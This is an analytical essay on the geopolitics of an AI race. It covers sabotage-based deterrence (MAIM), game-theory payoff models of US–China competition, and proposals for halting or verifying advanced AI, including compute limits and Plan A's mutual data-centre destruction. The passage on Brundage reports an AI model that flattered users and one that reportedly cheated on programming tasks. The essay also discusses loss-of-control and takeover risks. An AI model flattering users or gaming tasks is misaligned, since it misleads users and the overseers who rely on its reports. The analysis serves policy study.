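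Better security would weaken the less escalatory threats that MAIM relies on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore advise companies against aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy call for the opposite, so a government can't fully adopt either alongside MAIM.

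### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller, one of the RAND critics, considers the options of the country that might be attacked. In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he groups them into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, through measures such as hardening and concealment. It works only if attacking is expensive, because a cyberattack that costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 billion in damage is still worthwhile for the attacker.

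Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation so severe that an attack is not worth carrying out even if it succeeds. Mueller doubts that retaliation in kind would be enough, because a state that was losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple its rival's. A threat of nuclear war might deter the destruction of an entire AI industry, but it is unlikely to deter the corruption of a few files. Small attacks are also the easiest to deny, and a state that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment. Mueller therefore thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly desirable.

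Reassurance means making peace more attractive. Leaders who expect to lose everything may fight even when their chances are poor, as Japan's did in 1941. The United States could share technology or open its research to inspection. It could also deliberately leave its AI vulnerable, as MAIM's supporters suggest, though this would be difficult with an industry so large, varied and privately owned. Rewards also have a credibility problem, because the country giving them can stop. Mueller thinks they work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour.

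### What leaders believe

Mueller's chapter treats leaders' beliefs about the power of advanced AI as more important to deterrence than its actual power. Suppose a rival's decisive lead would do a state 100 units of harm, sabotage would halve the chance of that lead, and retaliation for the sabotage would do the state 20 units of harm. Its leaders should sabotage the rival's project if they put the chance of a decisive lead above 40 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent and they believe it is 50, they will start a conflict over a danger that would probably never have appeared. If they make the opposite mistake, they will do nothing while their rival pulls ahead.

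There is little evidence about what leaders believe. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The slogan doesn't show what Trump expects the winner to be able to do, but officials in Beijing can hear it too. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would want American research to continue.

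These beliefs create a difficulty for MAIM. China will threaten to sabotage American projects only if it thinks American superintelligence would be disastrous for it, so, as Delaney points out, a supporter of MAIM has reason to make Chinese officials more worried. But the same worry can lead to a preventive attack, which is why Mueller advises against overselling AI. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being worried enough to threaten sabotage, but not so worried that they skip its mildest forms.

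### If there is no single project

The threat has an obvious target if one laboratory is building one superintelligent agent, but a much less clear one if advanced AI is a large set of services that many companies improve at different paces. Suppose a country spreads its AI evenly over 200 data centres and doubles its total computing power every year. An enemy that destroyed 20 of them would remove 10 per cent of the total, which the country would normally add back in about eight weeks. The enemy would have to destroy half of them to set the country back by a year. Some of the data centres would also serve hospitals, banks and ports, so the campaign would look like an ordinary war against the whole economy.

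In Barnett's update to Drexler's model, a rival again has a more concentrated target. If most services are adapted from a few foundation models, the rival could try to disrupt the training of the next one. It would have to act before training finished, since developers can copy a finished model to many places. It would also have to decide that the new model was dangerous before anyone had built the services that would make it dangerous.

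A threat also works only if its target can comply. A government can cancel a single project, but under the patchwork hypothesis, general intelligence could emerge from a network of agents owned by hundreds of firms. In that case, no government would have made a bid for dominance, and none might be able to stop the process. Delaney notes that private companies already make many of the key decisions about American AI.

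A rival could instead threaten particular weapons that the services helped to build, such as interceptors or fleets of underwater drones. These take years to produce and are much easier to recognise than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But such threats would come too late to stop software that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures the leading country already has.

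## The AI race as a game, and what its payoffs assume

Supporters of MAIM want threats of sabotage to deter states that would otherwise race. Whether a state would race depends on what it expects to gain by winning, lose by coming second and risk by hurrying. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts use it to express these expectations as numbers, called payoffs, and work out what follows. Those who have done this for AI reach conflicting conclusions, largely because they start from different payoffs.

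### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives typical payoffs. The hunters get 3 each if both wait and 1 each if both leave. If only one leaves, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A hunter who expects the other to wait should therefore wait too, for 3 instead of 2, and one who expects the other to leave should leave, for 1 instead of nothing. This makes both waiting and both leaving stable, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing course alone.

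Raising the lone hunter's payoff from 2 to 4 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Each hunter now does better by leaving, whatever the other does, so both leave and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had stayed.

In a race for AI, a state that holds back is like the hunter who waits for the stag, and a state that races is like the hunter who leaves. Much of the dispute is about how well a state would do if it raced alone.

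### Root's models

Root models the competition between the United States and China in stages, starting with a prisoner's dilemma that the two play once. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. To illustrate with invented numbers, each country might get 10 if neither sabotages and 4 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 12 and its rival gets 2. MAIM's supporters would rather only threaten sabotage, but in this first model both countries carry it out and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

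Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI breakthroughs, lets the countries play repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each of these changes strengthens the incentive to compete. Finally, Root includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers want, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The two countries might then cooperate to prevent that spread.

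The result about repetition is surprising because repeated play often helps people cooperate. If nobody knows which round will be the last, players can punish cheating in a later round. But AGI might end the game before they can do so.

### When AGI ends the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models a race between two identical countries. It defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI and assumes that exactly one country develops it first, so a threshold and a single winner are built into the model. Each country chooses between careful and accelerated development. Acceleration improves its chance of coming first, but if either country accelerates, both incur a shared penalty that represents catastrophes such as loss of control.

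The one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma when

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

Here A is the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c the shared cost. The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating against a careful rival.

For example, suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and x is 30 per cent. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 76 before the shared loss, which is 16 more. It is therefore still better off accelerating if the shared loss is 10, but not if it is 20, when the game becomes a stag hunt. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

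Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue for an unknown number of rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. The example here assumes that each country can see what the other did in the previous round, and that both accelerate permanently once either does. It also keeps the shared cost at 10 and ignores any profits from AI before AGI arrives. Cheating then gives a country an advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round. Otherwise its rival speeds up too, and both end up in a reckless race worth 50 each instead of a careful one worth 60.

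If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, cheating is worth about 52 and careful development is worth 60, so cooperation can last. Cheating becomes the better choice once that chance passes 62.5 per cent. Two countries could therefore cooperate for years, then start racing when they thought AGI was close.

RAND's later model of restraint, in which states can cheat secretly, gives a similar result. The risk of detection deters less cheating as AGI seems to get nearer, because less time remains to punish it. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but it does not deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

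### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman grant two beliefs behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a state with these beliefs should be afraid to race, because it would have to get past three dangers to win.

One risk is war, because rivals who understood what was coming would have reason to attack before the project finished. The United States could avoid this if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that difficult. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States any spare time for safety. Secrecy creates a similar problem, because China keeps up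 if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

The state could also lose control of the system, which would threaten its makers' survival if it were able to defeat every army. Only very rapid progress would give a decisive lead, and it would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The third danger is that winning a race meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled the system would have as large an advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

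Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They infer that states could rely on quite imperfect means of checking each other.

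They also explain why a government that cares mostly about survival might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, with results the United States considers equally bad. So the United States builds it. If an agreement reduced the risk from China to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

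The lone racer's payoff of 2 is the weak point. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and surviving any attack might put that payoff above 10, which would return it to a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt such confidence, but a government could act on it even if it were mistaken.

### Drexler's table

Drexler assigns a much higher payoff to a power that races alone. In *Coercive Cooperation*, great powers can either cooperate on defence or try to dominate each other. He treats "peace through strength" as an attempt to dominate, because nobody can judge how much strength is enough when AI is changing so fast.

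| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 95 each | State −100, rival 100 |
| **State seeks domination** | State 100, rival −100 | "±100?" for both |

Drexler sets the payoff for dominating the world only 5 points above the payoff for cooperating because he expects advanced AI to make everyone materially rich. He admits that this may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. For a government that cared a lot about such things, the payoff for domination would have to be higher than 100.

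Drexler thinks states would choose to cooperate if they were well informed and confident in each other. In his view, they race because they have ruled out everything else. No state will accept domination by another, and most strategists consider a world of secure defences technically implausible. He finds this doubt about defences odd, since many of the same strategists assume that superintelligence could do almost anything else.

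Believing that cooperation is possible is also not enough to make a state cooperate. By his own numbers, a state that believed in such defences and was certain its rival would cooperate could still get 100 by racing instead of 95 by cooperating.

### Adding a chance of catching cheats

A simple calculation, which is not Drexler's, shows how much difference detection could make. Suppose mutual racing is worth 0 on average because each side is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 100. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. It gives 100 instead of 95 if the other state cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the other state races.

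Now let *q* be the chance that a state detects its rival's cheating in time to respond. Both sides then go back to racing, which is worth 0. A cheat expects 100 × (1 − *q*), and its victim expects to lose the same amount. If *r* is the probability that the rival cooperates, the two choices are worth:

- cooperating: 95*r* − 100(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)
- racing: 100(1 − *q*)*r*

Cooperating is at least as good as racing for a state when *r*, the probability it assigns to the other state cooperating, is at least (1 − *q*) ÷ 0.95, where *q* is the probability of catching a cheat in time. The threshold for *r* is about 53 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, and about 11 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent.

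Once *q* is above 5 per cent, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat. But when *q* is only slightly above 5 per cent, a state would need to be almost certain of its rival's cooperation before cooperating was the better choice, and rivals are seldom that certain of each other.

The calculation assumes two identical states that choose once, care only about average results and are equally good at detection. It also assumes that a state caught cheating in time keeps no advantage and suffers no further penalty. A retained advantage would make cooperation harder, while a penalty would make it easier. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would sometimes end cooperation between two honest states.

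The value of 0 for mutual racing may be too high, since a race could end in war or loss of control. If mutual racing is worth −50 on average, a state with an even chance of catching a rival that cheats should cooperate when it thinks the rival is at least 26 per cent likely to cooperate. With a value of 0, that threshold is 53 per cent.

### How the definition changes the payoffs

If advanced AI arrives at a sudden threshold, a rival has less time to notice cheating and respond, so *q* is lower. The winner may also be able to dominate everyone else, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse. If AI improves gradually, or several countries have similar systems, a state that races alone gains less and its rival has more time to catch up.

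The next table keeps the payoffs at 95 for cooperation and 0 for mutual racing, but changes the payoffs when one side races alone. Each percentage is the minimum probability of its rival cooperating that a state needs to see before it should cooperate itself.

| Gain to a lone racer, and loss to its rival | Half of cheats caught in time | 90 per cent of cheats caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 per cent | 2 per cent |
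| 100 | 53 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 200 | Racing is always better | 21 per cent |

Gradual progress gives inspectors more time, but each small step is also easier to explain away, so cheating isn't always easier to detect. Gradual progress lowers the stakes more reliably. When the stakes are only 20, states should be willing to cooperate at 21 per cent even if they can't detect cheating at all.

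If the AI might pursue goals of its own, even the state that wins the race may lose everything. Suppose this risk cuts the value of winning from 100 to 50. A state confident that its rival will hold back would then prefer to cooperate, which is worth 95, even if cheating could not be detected. The AI's agency therefore gives states a reason to hold back, even though the threshold and sole possession in the single-agent picture make winning more attractive.

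A race to build obedient AI services lacks this deterrent. If the services also gave the winner a lasting military lead, states might have more reason to race for them than for a dangerous superintelligent agent.

### Whether one state's restraint prevents disaster

A state may fear disaster and still race if it thinks holding back would make no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues this by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, a government with a 50 per cent chance of a successful first strike would need a prize worth 100 to risk losing 100 in a nuclear disaster, and a prize worth 1,000 to risk losing 1,000.

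In that paper's AI race, a state cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, because its rival may cause one anyway. How much harm the AI could do therefore has no effect on whether the state waits.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find something similar among companies. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes their model, in which firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

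The assumption that restraint makes no difference is open to doubt. If two projects each carry an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28 per cent, and stopping one project cuts it to 15 per cent. Stopping one does not reduce the risk if only the first project to finish can cause a catastrophe and the other would finish soon afterwards with the same risk. The case for restraint is therefore stronger if the danger comes from many projects over many years than from a single final step.

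Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of losing control affect a state's choice. Their states either pause, which they treat as the safest option, or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The results fall into four groups, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the rivals are:

- If both states consider the cost of catastrophe high enough, both pause, whatever the other does.
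- If they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In some cases between these, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it.

The last case makes it harder to advise the leading country. A pause may be safe for a leader with a large advantage, but it also gives a desperate rival its best opportunity.

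By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula omits safety, so any pause that the rival doesn't match makes a state less secure. Some officials may think this way, but the race follows almost directly from omitting safety.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which should make a pause more attractive to governments. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The letter and poll are better evidence about the views of experts and voters than about those of the leaders who would decide. In Predd and colleagues' crisis exercise, players who stressed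 safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Leaders who came to share the public's fears might well choose differently too.

### Not knowing who would win

The games so far assume that the players know their payoffs. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that real governments can't know theirs, because they are unsure how fast AI will advance, how a war would go, and what their rivals know. For example, Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years before American investigators discovered it in 2023. Secrecy also hides much of what a government knows from the analysts who advise it.

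Uncertainty alone doesn't make racing worse on average, since an even chance of gaining or losing 100 is still worth 0. But it matters to a government that dislikes enormous gambles, and it makes wishful thinking easier. If two governments each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each will value the race at 40, though they can't both be right. If they realised how little they know, both might move their estimates back towards zero.

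Roussel and colleagues' model supports part of Drexler's argument. When states are less sure what it would take to build superintelligence, neither state can count on winning a race, so pausing is the better choice in more cases. The leading state is more inclined to race when it is confident.

A clear lead is also dangerous, because the losing side might strike first. For example, Drexler mentions that it could set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would retaliate with a similar strike instead of bombing cities.

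### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is uncertainty, more about what rivals can already do and how they might react than about who will win. In her chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the riskiest, because that is when states are most likely to misjudge each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. AI progress is even harder to observe than a missile force, because much of it consists of private code and data.

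Kreps therefore argues that faster development could be safer if rivals can track it. It would shorten the period of confusion, and AGI could then help leaders foresee how an adversary might interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. Governments and companies could run separate simulations with shared rules for testing them, so that rivals at least worked from similar forecasts. She assumes countries will reveal enough, through published test results and visible computing use, for others to judge their progress, though she doesn't expect them to open their systems completely.

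Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that haste is already making AI less safe. Leading companies used to hold some new models for many months before releasing them, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods might explain some of the change, but Brundage reasons that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do.

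The University of Chicago model supports Brundage. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly also gives its competitors reason to slow down. This evidence is about companies. A government might be more careful with a system it expected to use in war, or less careful if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

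Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed, and she concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that keeps quiet, and China might see secrecy as an advantage. The nuclear comparison also supports her less than it seems to. Jervis, whose account of the security dilemma she uses, thought that leaders' ignorance had made the 1950s safer. Clear information is calming when it shows that nobody is about to win, but it could cause panic if one side is close to winning.

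The calculation based on Drexler's table shows roughly how much the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage matters. States that catch half of all cheating in time need to think a rival 53 per cent likely to cooperate. If faster development came with enough openness to raise detection to 90 per cent, the required likelihood would fall to 11 per cent. If it instead encouraged secrecy and left less time to react, so that detection fell to 30 per cent, the required likelihood would rise to 74 per cent. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, the faster development Kreps wants would undermine the openness she relies on.

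## Arms control and governance under each definition

Rivals who wanted to be more open with each other would first have to agree on what to disclose, which depends on what they are trying to control. If the danger is a superintelligent system, they would need to know whether anyone is about to create one. If advanced AI is a large set of services, they could hardly ban it without banning much of the modern economy, so they would have more reason to inspect the weapons those services help build.

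### Stopping superintelligence before anyone builds it

The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

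Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous system, so the proposed agreement sets cautious limits, measured in arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and place no controls on smaller ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips they found.

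If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the limit of 16 chips would make it hard for a small hidden group to break the ban, because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. They would need only about a week to reach the level that requires approval.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, the same 16 chips could match a run at the original banned level in about nine days. Some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

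Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview and track. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

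If a country broke the agreement openly, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its projects by other means. This resembles the sabotage in MAIM, except that states would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation.

A government that expects AI to remain an obedient tool has much less reason to accept all this. Scher and colleagues say that a halt is mainly a response to the danger of AI takeover, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one. They argue that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should justify it. They suggest starting with transparency measures that impose little burden and adding restrictions as political support grows.

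### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, would also delay superintelligence, but it would let AI advance much further first. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it describes what governments should do rather than what they probably will do.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training models, under a capability limit that the two governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, keep those AIs in guarded data centres and use them to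 work out how to make superintelligence safe.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project take opposite approaches to research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot a dangerous method and governments could agree to ban it. A commenter on the announcement objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret.

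The two groups also differ on how much hidden computing they would tolerate. Plan A expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country had 10 million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 150,000. Running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these could pass MIRI's banned level in less than two hours. Plan A accepts this because it calculates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share.

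To discourage cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. In the version that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, on the same terms. If either country caught the other cheating, it could bomb the other's data centres and stop sending the messages. The plan's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD).

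### More chips, a faster explosion

Forethought's main worry is that Plan A pauses software while the world keeps adding chips. In the scenario, total computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

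MACD is supposed to prevent this, but a country might not carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return, and the United States might already have copied its new models elsewhere. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Fear of retaliation deters attacks under mutual assured destruction, but under MACD it could protect the country that cheated.

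Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically, which would bring back the dangers of Dead Hand. It leans towards stopping chip production instead and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could still allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. Forethought still supports Plan A's basic aim.

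An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In its scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without clearer rules. Nuclear deterrence also benefits from radar that can detect incoming missiles, while the evidence of cheating on Plan A might be a disputed finding by a panel of experts. One Plan A author replied that even an agreement this loose would be much better than none, and that the group would welcome a better institution if someone designed one.

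The critic also fears that governments could read almost everything people ask an AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes this kind of worry as one of the most common objections to the plan. The author who replied to the critique said that the plan would still work if many more conversations were private, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

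The group sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like its plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments do adopt it.

### Controlling what states build with AI

Drexler would leave AI development largely alone and change what states build with it. He proposes defensive stability, in which rivals deploy so many verified defences that attacking becomes pointless. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he objects to calling some technologies "defense-dominant", because doing so assumes that states deploy attack and defence on a similar scale. If AI makes production cheap, and inspectors can confirm that nobody is building new offensive weapons, even an inefficient defence could win by sheer numbers.

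Suppose an interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile. A country that faces 1,000 missiles and has 10,000 interceptors can fire ten at each, and on average about one missile gets through. If its rival secretly expands its arsenal to 10,000 missiles, the country can fire only one interceptor at each, and about 5,000 get through. Defensive stability therefore depends as much on inspections that can detect such a buildup as on interceptors.

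In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that AI could move states from the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds to the safest. AI-designed defences would give defence the advantage, and inspectors would be able to tell defensive forces from offensive ones. But Jervis's example of the safest nuclear world had submarines that nobody could hunt down, which kept every country exposed to retaliation, and Drexler wants to remove that exposure. A country that finished its interceptors a year before its rival could spend that year threatening an attack with little fear of retaliation. So the two would have to deploy their defences in step and let inspectors confirm each stage.

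The inspectors would use structured transparency, which *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) presents as a way to reveal agreed facts without exposing everything else. Its tools include removing sensitive details from data and limiting which questions inspectors can ask, and how often. For example, software in a missile factory might check every missile that left and report to the rival only whether all of them were interceptors of an agreed type. States could also agree to keep some things hidden, such as where submarines patrol, while letting inspectors count the submarines in port.

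### The late pivot

Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now. He hopes they will instead prepare plans for a "late pivot", in which they compete until the dangers become hard to ignore and then quickly switch to building defences. Arms companies and military laboratories could keep much of their work, since a factory that makes missiles could make interceptors.

The timing depends on which capabilities AI provides first. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects them to arrive in roughly this order:

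1. Software that people can prove to be secure, because AI is already improving quickly at programming and mathematical proof.
2. Structured transparency, which needs trustworthy software.
3. Enormous productive capacity, which takes longer because factories are harder to develop than software or sensors.
4. The ability to design, deploy and adapt new systems at scale, which needs that productive capacity.
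5. Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons, which need everything before them.

He thinks that faster progress would shorten the intervals without changing the order. That order is encouraging for inspections, because the means of checking would exist before production expanded greatly. But the factories would also come before the defences, and an aggressor could use them to build missiles. States would need to agree on inspections before that happened, perhaps well before they saw enough danger to pivot.

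If a rival refuses to switch, Drexler proposes coercive cooperation, in which one state presses the other to accept an arrangement that benefits both, mainly by showing it how dangerous the race is. He borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what it would do anyway. "If you attack us, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning. He hopes analysts in the rival's government will come to agree, and that both countries can check the technical case for defences.

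If a rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, Drexler would take the refusal as a sign of hostile intent and consider further military preparations a natural response. But the rival might have refused because it doubted that the defences would work, and it might see those preparations very differently. Drexler himself argues that in an AI race nobody can tell a search for deterrence from a bid for superiority.

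Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can be enough. They think AI will almost certainly help create at least one catastrophic technology that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against, possibly a biological weapon. Even where defence wins in the end, as it may in cybersecurity, attackers could have AI tools before defenders have repaired their systems. Drexler replies that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism, so people wouldn't have to stop a pandemic after it starts. He admits that this immediately suggests dystopian possibilities. The monitoring would also need to be working before the first attack, which his order of development doesn't guarantee.

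### The dead zone

Defensive stability requires inspectors to tell one kind of weapon from another, but with AI they may not even be able to tell a weapon from a civilian product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between a technology's civilian and military uses affects cooperation over it. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are both almost identical in appearance and so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose valuable secrets.

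A nuclear power station is easier to inspect than an AI model. It sits apart from most of a country's other industry, so an international inspector who visits it learns little about the army. An inspector who wants to know whether a logistics model is used to plan grocery deliveries or an invasion may have to see its code, its training data and how people use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

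They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it might look like a cargo vessel. With new software, drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield.

A project to create superintelligence could be easier to recognise, at least while it needs thousands of chips in one place. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI development has too few such choke points for one dominant country to control it, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. The disagreement is partly about what governments would try to control, since they can trace new chips much more easily than they can restrict the use of existing models.

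### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that states deliberately make military AI look different from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, both countries had put missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, and kept space rockets above ground, where they could lift more. This unintentionally made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart.

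A small group of leading states and companies could do the same for AI through what the two call an "AI cartel". Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, or require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy its military AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, already works somewhat like this.

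Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe give three examples from other industries:

- Wood with a certificate from the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers won't stock wood without one.
- American chemical companies faced possible losses of $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- The diamond trade's Kimberley Process gives companies the help of customs agencies in 86 countries, which they could never organise themselves.

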